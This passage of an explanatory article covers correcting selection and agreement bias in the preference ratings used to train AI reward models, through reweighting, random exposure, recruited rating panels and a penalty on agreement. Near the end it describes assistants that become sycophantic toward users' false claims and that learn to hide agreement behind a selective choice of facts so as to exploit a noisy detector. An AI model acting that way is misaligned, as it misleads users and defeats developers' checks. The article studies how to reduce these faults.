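Confidence intervals can hide the problem. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) examined logs of banner ads that showed up to six products. For banners with four or more products, some weights were so large compared with the number of records that the usual formulas for confidence intervals probably failed.

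An assistant's answer involves a much longer sequence of choices than a banner does. If a new policy is 5 percent more likely than the old one to choose each word of a 200-word answer, the answer's weight is 1.05 to the power of 200, or more than 17,000. A developer could instead weight broad kinds of answers, such as those that favor side A, but would need a reliable way to sort answers into those kinds and would have to assume that the old policy's few answers favoring side B resemble the new policy's.

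#### Clipping

Engineers usually cap huge weights, which is called clipping. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) explains that a lower cap makes the estimate steadier but more biased. On contested subjects, clipping predictably moves the result back toward the people and answers that are already common in the data, because the scarcest ones have the largest weights. If the developer in the worked example caps every weight at 15, A's answer wins 60 percent of the weighted ratings, which undoes almost half of the correction.

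The exact cap may not matter much if the old and new policies are fairly similar. *Beyond IPS* (2026) tested caps from 1 to 100 in simulations of an advertising system, using a classifier to estimate the weights. The errors with caps of 10, 20 and 100 differed by only about half a percentage point. When the effective sample size was 20 to 40 percent of the original, these caps reduced the error by 4 to 8 points compared with no weighting. Reweighting is much harder when a policy has almost stopped giving one side's answer, because the effective sample size can be far smaller. In the ten-round example, it is below 1 percent of the original.

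#### Self-normalization

Another refinement is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users:

estimate = Σ (oᵢ · yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (oᵢ / pᵢ)

If an unusually large number of heavily weighted users respond, both sums rise and the error partly cancels. The method introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. In the film test, this version reduced the typical error for one set of predictions from 0.031 to 0.012 but did not help with a measure of ranking quality. It helps a developer measure a reward model's accuracy more than it helps to train one because, as Schnabel and colleagues note, dividing every candidate model's total penalty by the same number does not change which model has the lowest total.

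### A second chance to be right

A developer could also avoid weights altogether by predicting the missing ratings from the existing ones. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined both approaches for problems such as choosing online ads, and researchers later adopted the method for recommenders. The estimate is

estimate = (1/N) · Σ [mᵢ + oᵢ · (yᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ]

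where mᵢ is the predicted choice of user i. The formula starts from the prediction for everybody, then uses the weighted ratings to correct the prediction's errors.

The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is accurate if either the predictions or the propensities are good. Suppose the developer in the worked example predicts that every user has a 65 percent chance of choosing A's answer, which is too low for side A and too high for side B. With the correct weights of 10 and 20, the correction is −9 percentage points and the estimate is 56 percent. Suppose instead that the developer wrongly gives everyone a propensity of 8 percent but correctly predicts 80 percent for side A and 20 percent for side B. The errors within each side cancel out, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again 56 percent. If the developer makes both mistakes, the estimate stays at 65 percent.

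This protection can fail because the same gap in the data can bias both the prediction model and the weights. In the case where B-side users who preferred A's answer were more likely to rate, 28 percent of side B's ratings favored A's answer, although only 20 percent of B-side users preferred it. A prediction model trained on those ratings learns the 28 percent, and weights based on each side's average rating rate do not correct it. The doubly robust estimate is 59 percent, the same as with weights alone.

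### Weighting to a public, and after opinions change

The 56 percent figure describes the assistant's users. To describe a public split evenly between the sides, the developer multiplies the A-side weights by 0.5/0.6 and the B-side weights by 0.5/0.4. With the new weights of about 8.3 and 25, each answer wins half of the weighted ratings, so the reward gap is zero. The loss of precision is modest, since the 800 weighted ratings give about as much precision as 600 unweighted ones.

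To reweight the ratings by opinion, the developer has to know which side each rater is on. Companies are more likely to know users' location or age, which predict opinions only roughly. Suppose 70 percent of A-side people and 30 percent of B-side people live in cities, both among users and in the public. Weighting the ratings so that half come from cities and half from elsewhere lowers A's win rate only from 65 to 63 percent, because within each place A-side people still make up a larger share of users than of the public and rate more often.

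The two sides may also use the assistant for different subjects. In an earlier example, each side supplied half of all ratings, but most prompts about gun laws came from A-side users and most prompts about rent control came from B-side users. Weights that balance the total number of ratings from each side would change nothing there, so the developer would need separate weights for each subject.

#### If exposure has changed users' minds

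Weighting can correct for who rates, but not for changes in their opinions. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that recent work on selection bias usually assumes that a user's rating of an item follows the same pattern in the collected data as in the target population. If agreeable or one-sided answers have changed what users think, even weighting by the exact probability that each rating is observed recovers only their current opinions.

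Suppose exposure to the assistant has moved a quarter of the B-side users to side A. The user base is now split 70/30, and A's answer would win 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 percent of ratings if everyone rated. Correcting for response rates recovers that figure, which accurately describes what users now prefer but still includes the assistant's influence on them.

Demographic weights do not remove this influence, because users' ages and addresses stay the same when their opinions change. In the case most favorable to weighting, everyone in cities was on side A before the exposure and everyone elsewhere was on side B. If a quarter of the users outside cities then switch, that group picks A's answer 35 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. Weighting the two groups equally gives A's answer 57.5 percent of the choices, although the wider public is still evenly split.

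| Ratings used | A's win rate | Reward gap | A's share after training (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 65% | 0.62 | 86% |
| Weighted for response rates | 56% | 0.24 | 67% |
| Weighted to an evenly split public | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| After a quarter of side B switches, weighted for response rates | 62% | 0.49 | 81% |
| After the same switch, weighted to the public by place | 57.5% | 0.30 | 71% |

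The last column assumes that training starts from a policy that gives the two answers equally often. If the developer instead continues from the latest policy each round, even correct weights only slow the drift. At β = 1, a gap of 0.24 raises A's share from 50 to 77 percent in five rounds. With the unweighted ratings, A's share reaches 96 percent.

#### Agreement bias survives the weights

These corrections reduce a fixed lean but do much less to reduce agreement bias. When every prompt reveals the user's side, only A-side users rate the answers to A-side prompts. Correcting for response rates gives each of those ratings a weight of 10, so the gap stays at 1.39. Weighting the ratings to match the public also leaves the gap unchanged, because it multiplies all the ratings of a given prompt by the same number.

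To learn what the whole public thinks of an answer to an A-side prompt, the developer needs ratings from B-side users. Their chance of rating such an answer is zero, so there are no ratings to scale up. In practice, a few might exist because some B-side users write prompts that sound as if they came from side A, but reweighting would then use these untypical users to represent everyone on their side.

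### Reward models built from copies and upvotes

Two related papers from 2026 apply these ideas to reward models. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, uses clicks, copies and upvotes as training data. This feedback can be mistaken, and it tends to come from users who feel strongly about an answer. The training penalty therefore allows for mistaken feedback and weights each example by its inverse propensity. The paper reports gains of 49.2 percent on WildGuardMix and 32.7 percent on HarmBench, two tests of whether an assistant refuses harmful requests.

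The method aims to remove "user preference bias", the abstract's term for users' habit of rating only answers that provoke a strong reaction. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on public datasets about helpfulness, general quality and safety, so the results do not show whether the method would reduce a political lean.

The second paper deals with silence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that someone who does not copy an answer may have disliked it or may simply have had no use for a copy. People often copy a good factual answer, for example, but rarely copy a friendly chat. The paper models a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

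copy = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the user likes the answer, and action is 1 if the user is disposed to give feedback on it. The user copies the answer only when both are 1, so the absence of a copy doesn't show whether the user disliked the answer or wasn't disposed to give feedback. Han and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with Meta's chatbot. Their classifier treated every response without a heart as a negative example, so its score combined how much people liked a response with how likely they were to leave hearts on responses of that kind.

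The new method, ImplicitRM, trains one small network to predict preference and another to predict action, both on top of the same language model. For each answer that nobody copied, it uses the current predictions to estimate the chance of each of three cases: the user liked the answer but didn't act, disliked it and would have acted, or disliked it and would not have acted. It then trains both networks on these estimates and repeats.

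Wang and colleagues tested reweighting on three datasets with known labels, hiding some of the labels to imitate users who leave no rating. They measured accuracy by R-squared, which is 1 when predictions match the true labels perfectly and 0 when they are no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall quality) | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
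| Silence treated as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R-squared of the 16 methods compared on all three datasets. Simple weighting hardly helped on UltraFeedback and made results worse on HelpSteer, which counts against the claim that imperfect weights are better than none. Wang and colleagues attribute the weighting methods' weak results to their still treating every user who leaves no rating as dissatisfied. That assumption is separate from the weighting itself, which lets one rating stand for several people.

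Rewards from ImplicitRM also produced safer assistants. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with them scored 0.926 on HarmBench, compared with 0.838 when the reward model had treated silence as dislike. Removing either of the method's two corrections, one for silence and one for unequal propensities, made it perform worse. However, the paper labels the two reduced versions inconsistently in its text and table, so the results do not show which correction matters more.

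#### How realistic the silence was

The simulation modeled missing feedback more simply than it occurs in practice. As the paper describes it, the chance that a user acted on an answer was 1 if they liked it and 0.5 if they disliked it. The team then hid feedback on liked answers at random until a chosen share remained. Disliked answers cannot produce a copy, and every liked answer seems to have had the same chance of producing one, whether it was factual or conversational, even though the difference between these two kinds of answer was the paper's reason for modeling propensity.

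Under that rule, a reward model that treats silence as dislike would underestimate approval of every answer by about the same factor but still rank the answers correctly. The underestimation lowers R-squared a lot but matters less for training a policy, which depends on how answers compare with one another. The better HarmBench scores suggest that the method did more than correct the overall level of estimated approval.

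The correction also helps more when more feedback is missing. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R-squared was about 0.65 higher than the untreated model's when one in ten liked answers got feedback, and about 0.10 higher when nine in ten did. Thumbs ratings on real assistants are much rarer than one in ten, so the correction would matter more there, but the experiment did not test whether it still works at those rates.

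The datasets also gave each answer a single correct label. On a contested question, one user may like an answer that another dislikes, and the two may differ in how often they give feedback. ImplicitRM's mathematical argument assumes that, for a given text, whether a user gives feedback is unrelated to whether they like the answer. That assumption would fail if one side of a dispute were angrier and gave feedback more often.

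#### One copy rate, two explanations

The method also has a problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose users copy a certain kind of answer 30 percent of the time. Perhaps 60 percent of them like it and half of those copy it (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), or perhaps 50 percent like it and 60 percent of those copy it (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). The logs would look the same in both cases.

ImplicitRM's calculations would reproduce whichever explanation they started from. If its networks predict 0.6 for preference and 0.5 for action, the method estimates that 43 percent of the users who did not copy the answer liked it. Adding them to those who copied it gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43 = 0.6, the original preference figure. If the networks predict 0.5 and 0.6 instead, the share is 29 percent and the total is 0.5, so training would not change either pair of predictions.

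Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated chances for silent users are the true ones, but the logs don't determine the true chances. The formulas also treat preference and action symmetrically, so swapping the two networks' predictions would fit the copies equally well. The good test results presumably depend on other features of the training, such as the networks' starting points, or on regularities in the data.

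Suppose 30 percent of users copy an answer supporting a ban on cars in the city center and 20 percent copy one opposing it. The first answer may be more popular, or the two may be equally popular, with supporters of the ban more likely to be writing leaflets that need text. The developer can decide between these explanations only by assuming something about how often each group copies answers or by collecting a different kind of evidence, such as a survey of randomly chosen people.

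### Whose preferences the weights should represent

Reweighting can make the ratings resemble those of a chosen population, but the company has to decide which population to choose. It might reasonably choose its own users, because they are the people the assistant serves. In the worked example, that means accepting a gap of 0.24 in favor of side A. One argument for choosing the wider public is that some people may have stayed away because the assistant leaned against them, and weighting only to current users ignores their opinions.

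Even representing "the users" can mean giving each conversation one vote or giving each person one vote. Suppose both sides rate equally often per question, but each A-side user asks twice as many questions as each B-side user. With a 60/40 user base, side A then supplies 75 percent of the ratings, and A's answer again wins 65 percent. That figure is correct if each conversation gets one vote, but it should be 56 percent if each person does. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users of ChatGPT were more likely than others to use the feedback buttons, which suggests that the choice matters in practice.

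An assistant with users in many countries also has no single population to match. Weighting the ratings to match one country's population could create a political bias in another, and a global average would give the largest countries the most influence over answers about other countries' politics. Separate weights for each country would require giving the reward model the user's location, which makes it easier for the assistant to repeat views that are already common there.

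A representative sample can also be wrong. If most of the public holds a mistaken belief about a vaccine, perfectly weighted ratings will reward the mistake, so a developer who wants accurate answers needs a separate reward for accuracy. On questions of value, even when the ratings accurately reflect 56 percent support for a view, strong optimization raises that view's share of the answers to 67 percent. A developer who wants the assistant to present both sides in proportion therefore has to change how it uses the reward as well as how it weights the ratings.

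Choosing weights is hardest after users have changed their minds. If the developer had recorded that the user base was once split 60/40, it could weight the 3,000 remaining B-side users to count as the original 4,000, and A's answer would return to 56 percent. That would be right if the assistant had persuaded the other 1,000 with one-sided arguments. But if it had taught them something true, the reweighted ratings would no longer reflect what they had learned. Conlon and Schwardmann's trial, in which people made smaller errors after talking to a chatbot, suggests that some changes of mind do come from learning, but the developer can't tell which ones from a thumbs-up.

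## Whether changing what is shown, and who is asked, removes the bias

Reweighting works only if each answer has enough ratings. After ten continued rounds of the worked example, the assistant gives side B's answer 0.2 percent of the time, so only about two of every 1,000 ratings are of that answer, and giving those two more weight cannot make them representative. With a sampling correction, the developer avoids this problem by choosing which answers to show or whom to ask before collecting ratings. This is more burdensome than reweighting because the developer has to give some users a different answer or pay people to rate.

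### Answers the policy would rarely write

The simplest sampling correction is to choose some of the answers at random. Suppose that in a random 10 percent of conversations, the assistant ignores its policy and picks between the two answers by coin toss. B's answer then appears in about 5 percent of conversations. The largest weight falls from 250 to below 10, and 1,000 ratings are now equivalent to about 200 unweighted ones, up from about 8. Because the choice is random, the users who see the unusual answer are also no different, on average, from everyone else.

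The coin toss gives some users an answer they like less. In 10,000 conversations, it would produce B's answer about 500 times. With a 60/40 user base, 280 of those users would have preferred A's answer and 220 would have preferred B's, so the coin toss would disappoint only about 60 more people than it pleased. The harm is much greater when the rare answer is false or dangerous, and nobody should receive a wrong drug dose for the sake of better data.

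Showing both answers side by side is easier on users, because they still get the one they prefer. It also supplies the comparison that the reward model lacks. By the tenth round, only about eight of 1,000 pairs compare A's answer with B's. If the developer set aside 5 percent of the pairs for this comparison, the total would rise to about 57, and the typical error in the estimated gap would fall from about 0.75 to 0.28.

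Random exposure corrects for the policy's influence on the ratings, but it doesn't change who rates. If A-side users still supply three quarters of the ratings, the developer will get a more precise estimate of the same misleading gap, 0.62. Random exposure also doesn't reduce agreement bias. When prompts reveal the user's side, A-side users who see both answers still pick their own side's answer 80 percent of the time.

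### Where the other answer comes from

The lottery requires the developer to have a B-side answer to show, and drawing more answers from the current policy may not produce one. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the answers people want with those language models write. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about everyday requests, such as travel tips. For each request, participants chose among a language model's default answer and three that the researchers had prepared to differ in values. One set might contrast traditional with secular values, with a balanced answer in between, while another might contrast economic security with self-expression.

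People in every country varied widely on both scales. When 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that contained only 41 percent of people's scores. These scales are not party positions, though the researchers note that they correlate with common political divides.

Preference datasets typically offer raters at most four answers per prompt. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from one model, the set included a traditional answer 15 percent of the time and a security-minded one 30 percent of the time. Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably raise these figures. Asking for all four answers at once, with an instruction that they represent diverse values, raised them to 60 and 53 percent. The team calls this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind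 of answer makes a second answer of that kind less likely.

The next experiment tested how much the set of candidate answers limits what a model can learn from preference data. The team had a language model choose between answers to PRISM prompts based on which better fit a target value, such as tradition, then trained Llama models on these choices. When the candidates were ordinary answers, even from 21 different models, the trained models beat their original versions about as often as expected by chance. When the candidates came from negatively correlated sampling, the trained models won roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. The experiment shows what models can learn from such a dataset, but because an AI judge both made the choices and graded the results, it doesn't show what they would learn from real raters' choices.

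Even a well-balanced panel cannot express a preference for an answer it never sees. Suppose an evenly split panel rates the tenth round's 1,000 pairs, only eight of which are mixed. The correct gap is zero, but with so few mixed pairs the estimate will typically be off by about 0.7, which is more than the lean the panel was supposed to remove.

When a model is asked to write answers that take particular positions, it may argue less well for an unfamiliar one. Raters may then reject the answer for its quality, and the reward model may learn to reject the position. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrated this problem with correlated features. A developer would have to check the answers for quality before collecting ratings.

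### Who does the rating

Independent raters, who judge answers to other people's prompts, reduce agreement bias but not other biases that most of them share. They also know less than the user who asked, so they can't tell whether a recipe suited the user's kitchen or whether the code ran on the user's computer.

A recruited panel addresses a different problem, that of relying on users who choose to give feedback. The company pays selected people to rate everything they see and uses quotas to set how many come from each group.

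*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, collected in late 2023. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. The British and American samples roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and quotas kept any one region from dominating the rest of the sample. Participants held up to six conversations, two of them about something controversial in their own community. Up to four of 21 language models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a sliding scale.

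The choice of raters changed which models did well. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among Americans, another fell seven among participants in Asia, and a third rose seven among those in Africa. The topic of conversation also mattered. A small model called Zephyr did very well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a panel choose one model for everyone. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people, let each panel pick its favorite model, and checked how the rest of the population had rated it. Smaller panels were more likely to make a poor choice. All-male panels tended to choose models that other people liked less. Panels of 100 white Americans did slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse for non-white people, so a better average can hide a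 worse result for a minority. The most popular model was the top choice of only 45 percent of the Americans who saw it alongside others.

These quotas did not cover political views. Balancing age or gender, like reweighting by place, may leave most of a political imbalance uncorrected. Ali and colleagues did try to balance their American and German raters across the political spectrum, but conservatives remained underrepresented.

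The way a developer combines ratings can also undo some of the benefit of recruiting a mixed panel. If the panel is 60 percent A-side, A's answer wins 56 percent of individual choices. If groups of five vote and the developer keeps only each group's majority choice, A's answer wins 61 percent, and the reward gap nearly doubles, from 0.24 to 0.45. Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced the toxicity of assistants' answers by about 53 percent more than training on majority votes, and about six times as much as training only on unanimous ratings. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since raters disagreed in about 85 percent of cases.

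*Community Alignment*, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built after their survey, combines varied answers with a recruited panel. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, about two thirds of them in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. For each opening prompt, raters chose among three deliberately varied answers and one default answer. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree.

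This design may explain why Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreement in Community Alignment than in Chatbot Arena, although the datasets differ in many other ways. It is only a partial test of independent raters, because participants also wrote some of the opening prompts and all the later messages. PRISM's participants wrote every prompt.

A panel is expensive to maintain. Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, and their judgments may not stay useful for long. When Meta's chat characters changed, a reward model trained on older comparisons lost much of its accuracy within a month. A developer would therefore have to bring the panel back regularly to judge answers from the latest policy.

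### Testing users for bias

Changing who rates does not reveal whether a rater's choices reflect an informed preference. Biechy, Li and colleagues (*From Observation to Intervention*, 2026) studied when an observer could tell whether they do. In their mathematical model, a user repeatedly picks among several options, each with its own unknown chance of success, and learns from the results. The observer sees the picks but not the results.

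One kind of biased user misperceives results at a fixed rate. This user recognizes a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to have a rate of

ν = u · μ + v · (1 − μ)

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, for example, an option that succeeds 60 percent of the time seems to the biased user to succeed 51 percent of the time. An unbiased user whose options actually succeeded at the rates ν would make each pick with the same probability as the biased user, so watching their picks, for however long, cannot distinguish the two. In simulations, even the best possible classifier was right only half the time.

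The other kind of user has confirmation bias, so the more they trust an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user can get stuck with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users got stuck this way. Whether an observer could identify these users from their picks alone is an open question.

The observer can expose users with confirmation bias by making the favored option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on the option, while a user with confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In the main simulation, the observer could classify users with 95 percent accuracy after 16 rounds if it forced them to keep picking the option, and after 27 rounds if it let them choose freely. Letting them choose imposed fewer failures on unbiased users, about 10 instead of 16. But the method does not work for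 every bias. The observer learns nothing from forced failures if a user has a fixed rate of misperception but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0).

The researchers tested the method only on simulated users and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which played both observer and user. They say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, that systems should never fabricate outcomes, and that detecting a bias does not correct it. They recommend tests with consenting volunteers and real counterevidence.

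The idea is also hard to apply to political ratings. Unlike a failed booking, an answer about abortion has no result with a correct description that an observer could alter. Users who ignore contrary evidence may also be right. The more useful lesson for developers is that more logs cannot settle some questions. Random exposure is a milder intervention because it gives users a different answer without deceiving them.

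### Holding the mix steady

A developer could also leave the first round's ratings alone and try to stop later rounds from exaggerating them. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) start with 10,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. They use GPT-4o to infer why each preferred answer won, in five categories that include style, tone and harmlessness. They then train a classifier to predict which features people would want for a given prompt, and adjust its predictions so that the overall mix matches the original data. If people chose 30 percent of the original answers for their clarity, 30 percent of the new prompts are assigned clarity. Each prompt's features are turned into written instructions, which the assistant follows when it writes the next round's answers.

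After four rounds, the mix of features in the assistant's answers had barely changed, while it drifted steadily under two standard methods. The assistant's win rate on a test of general quality was slightly higher, at 15.2 percent compared with 13.1 and 14.2 percent. On a test of whether the assistant prefers harmless answers, accuracy rose from 47 to 73 percent, while it fell under the other two methods. Without the adjustment, the win rate fell to 12.5 percent.

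In the worked example, the method would stop the compounding that raises A's share to 96 percent in five rounds. But it would also preserve any bias in the original ratings and any preference that users later had good reason to abandon. The experiment did not include political positions, and adding them would require a classifier that recognizes which side an answer takes. It also didn't include users. After the first round, the assistant's own probabilities decided which answer won, so the results don't show how well the method would work with feedback from people whose views were changing.

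### A penalty on agreement

The main alternative to better sampling is to accept the ratings and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues require that training not make the assistant agree with a false claim more often than the base policy did. Many policies would satisfy this requirement, so they choose the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Closeness here means low KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

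Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the average exponentiated scores of agreeing and other answers. To cancel the increase, the new policy has to divide those odds by the same ratio. The smallest way to do this is to scale down all agreeing answers equally. Changing their probabilities relative to one another would move the policy further from the original without reducing agreement, and reducing agreement below the base rate would be more than the requirement demands. Since scores enter the formula as exp(β · r), the scaling amounts to subtracting a constant from the score of every agreeing answer:

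corrected reward = r − λ · A, where λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

A is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 otherwise. If training would not have increased agreement, the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example of tactful and fawning answers, m₁ is 1.35 times m₀ at β = 1, so the penalty is 0.30. Agreement returns from 57 to 50 percent, and the assistant still almost never gives fawning answers, so it keeps what it learned about tact. A penalty of 1 would cut agreement to 33 percent, which a developer might well prefer when the claim is false. The smallest correction leaves the assistant as sycophantic as the base policy, which may already be quite high in sycophancy.

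#### Detecting agreement

The penalty works only as well as the detector that supplies A. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe that reads the assistant's internal activations. They also warn that agreement is often implicit, and that a policy trained against a noisy detector may exploit the detector's mistakes.

Suppose half of the base policy's answers correct the user, a quarter agree openly and a quarter agree through a selective choice of facts. The reward model scores both kinds of agreement 1 point higher than a correction. At β = 1, training without a penalty would raise total agreement to 73 percent, while a penalty based on a perfect detector would keep it at 50 percent. If the detector missed the selective answers, agreement would reach 65 percent. The assistant would also hide its agreement more often, with selective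 answers making up 48 percent of all answers, compared with 37 percent without a penalty.

Shapira and colleagues did not train an assistant with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. That supports the general approach, but no one has yet tested whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

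#### What happens to a fixed lean

The penalty applies only when a user has made a false claim, so it does nothing about a reward model that favors one side of a dispute over values. Extending it to such disputes would help only in part. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single shared penalty, which keeps average agreement from rising. The reward model in the car-ban example has a fixed lean of 0.6 toward a ban and an agreement bias of 0.8. If supporters and opponents are equally common and the base policy gives both answers equally often, the shared penalty is 0.8, which cancels the agreement bias but leaves the lean toward a ban unchanged.

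| The user's view | Gap in favor of the ban | With a shared penalty | With a separate penalty for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the ban | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Opposes the ban | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Not stated | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The shared penalty removes the agreement bias but leaves the lean unchanged. Separate penalties would also remove the lean for these two users, but not for someone who only asks whether the ban is a good idea, because that person has stated no view to agree with.

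### Whether a reward model's opinions change

No published study appears to have measured the political or moral views encoded in a reward model before and after applying any of these corrections. Kirk and colleagues compared finished assistants, Zhang and colleagues trained assistants on an AI judge's choices, and Kim and colleagues used no separate reward model. Prompting is no substitute, since Elle found no evidence that it could steer reward models away from their existing biases.

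The closest evidence comes from experiments in which Christian and colleagues tracked reward models' values during training on ordinary preference data. The Gemma-based model, which had favored words about relationships, came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model, which had favored words about achievement, came to score "families" and "compromises" higher. So preference data can change what a reward model values, even when nobody has selected the data for that purpose. But the change was slow, taking roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two models close together.

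By that standard, PRISM's roughly 27,000 rated exchanges would probably leave many of a base model's views unchanged, while Community Alignment is large enough to have a noticeable effect. This comparison is rough, because a rating of answers chosen to differ in values should teach a model more about values than a rating of answers about recipes or code. Both datasets are public, so researchers could test the effect of balancing the panel by training reward models from two base models on Community Alignment, once with all the comparisons and once with only those from a politically or demographically lopsided group of raters. If the two versions of each model gave matched political answers similar scores, balancing the panel would have made little difference to the opinions it was meant to correct.
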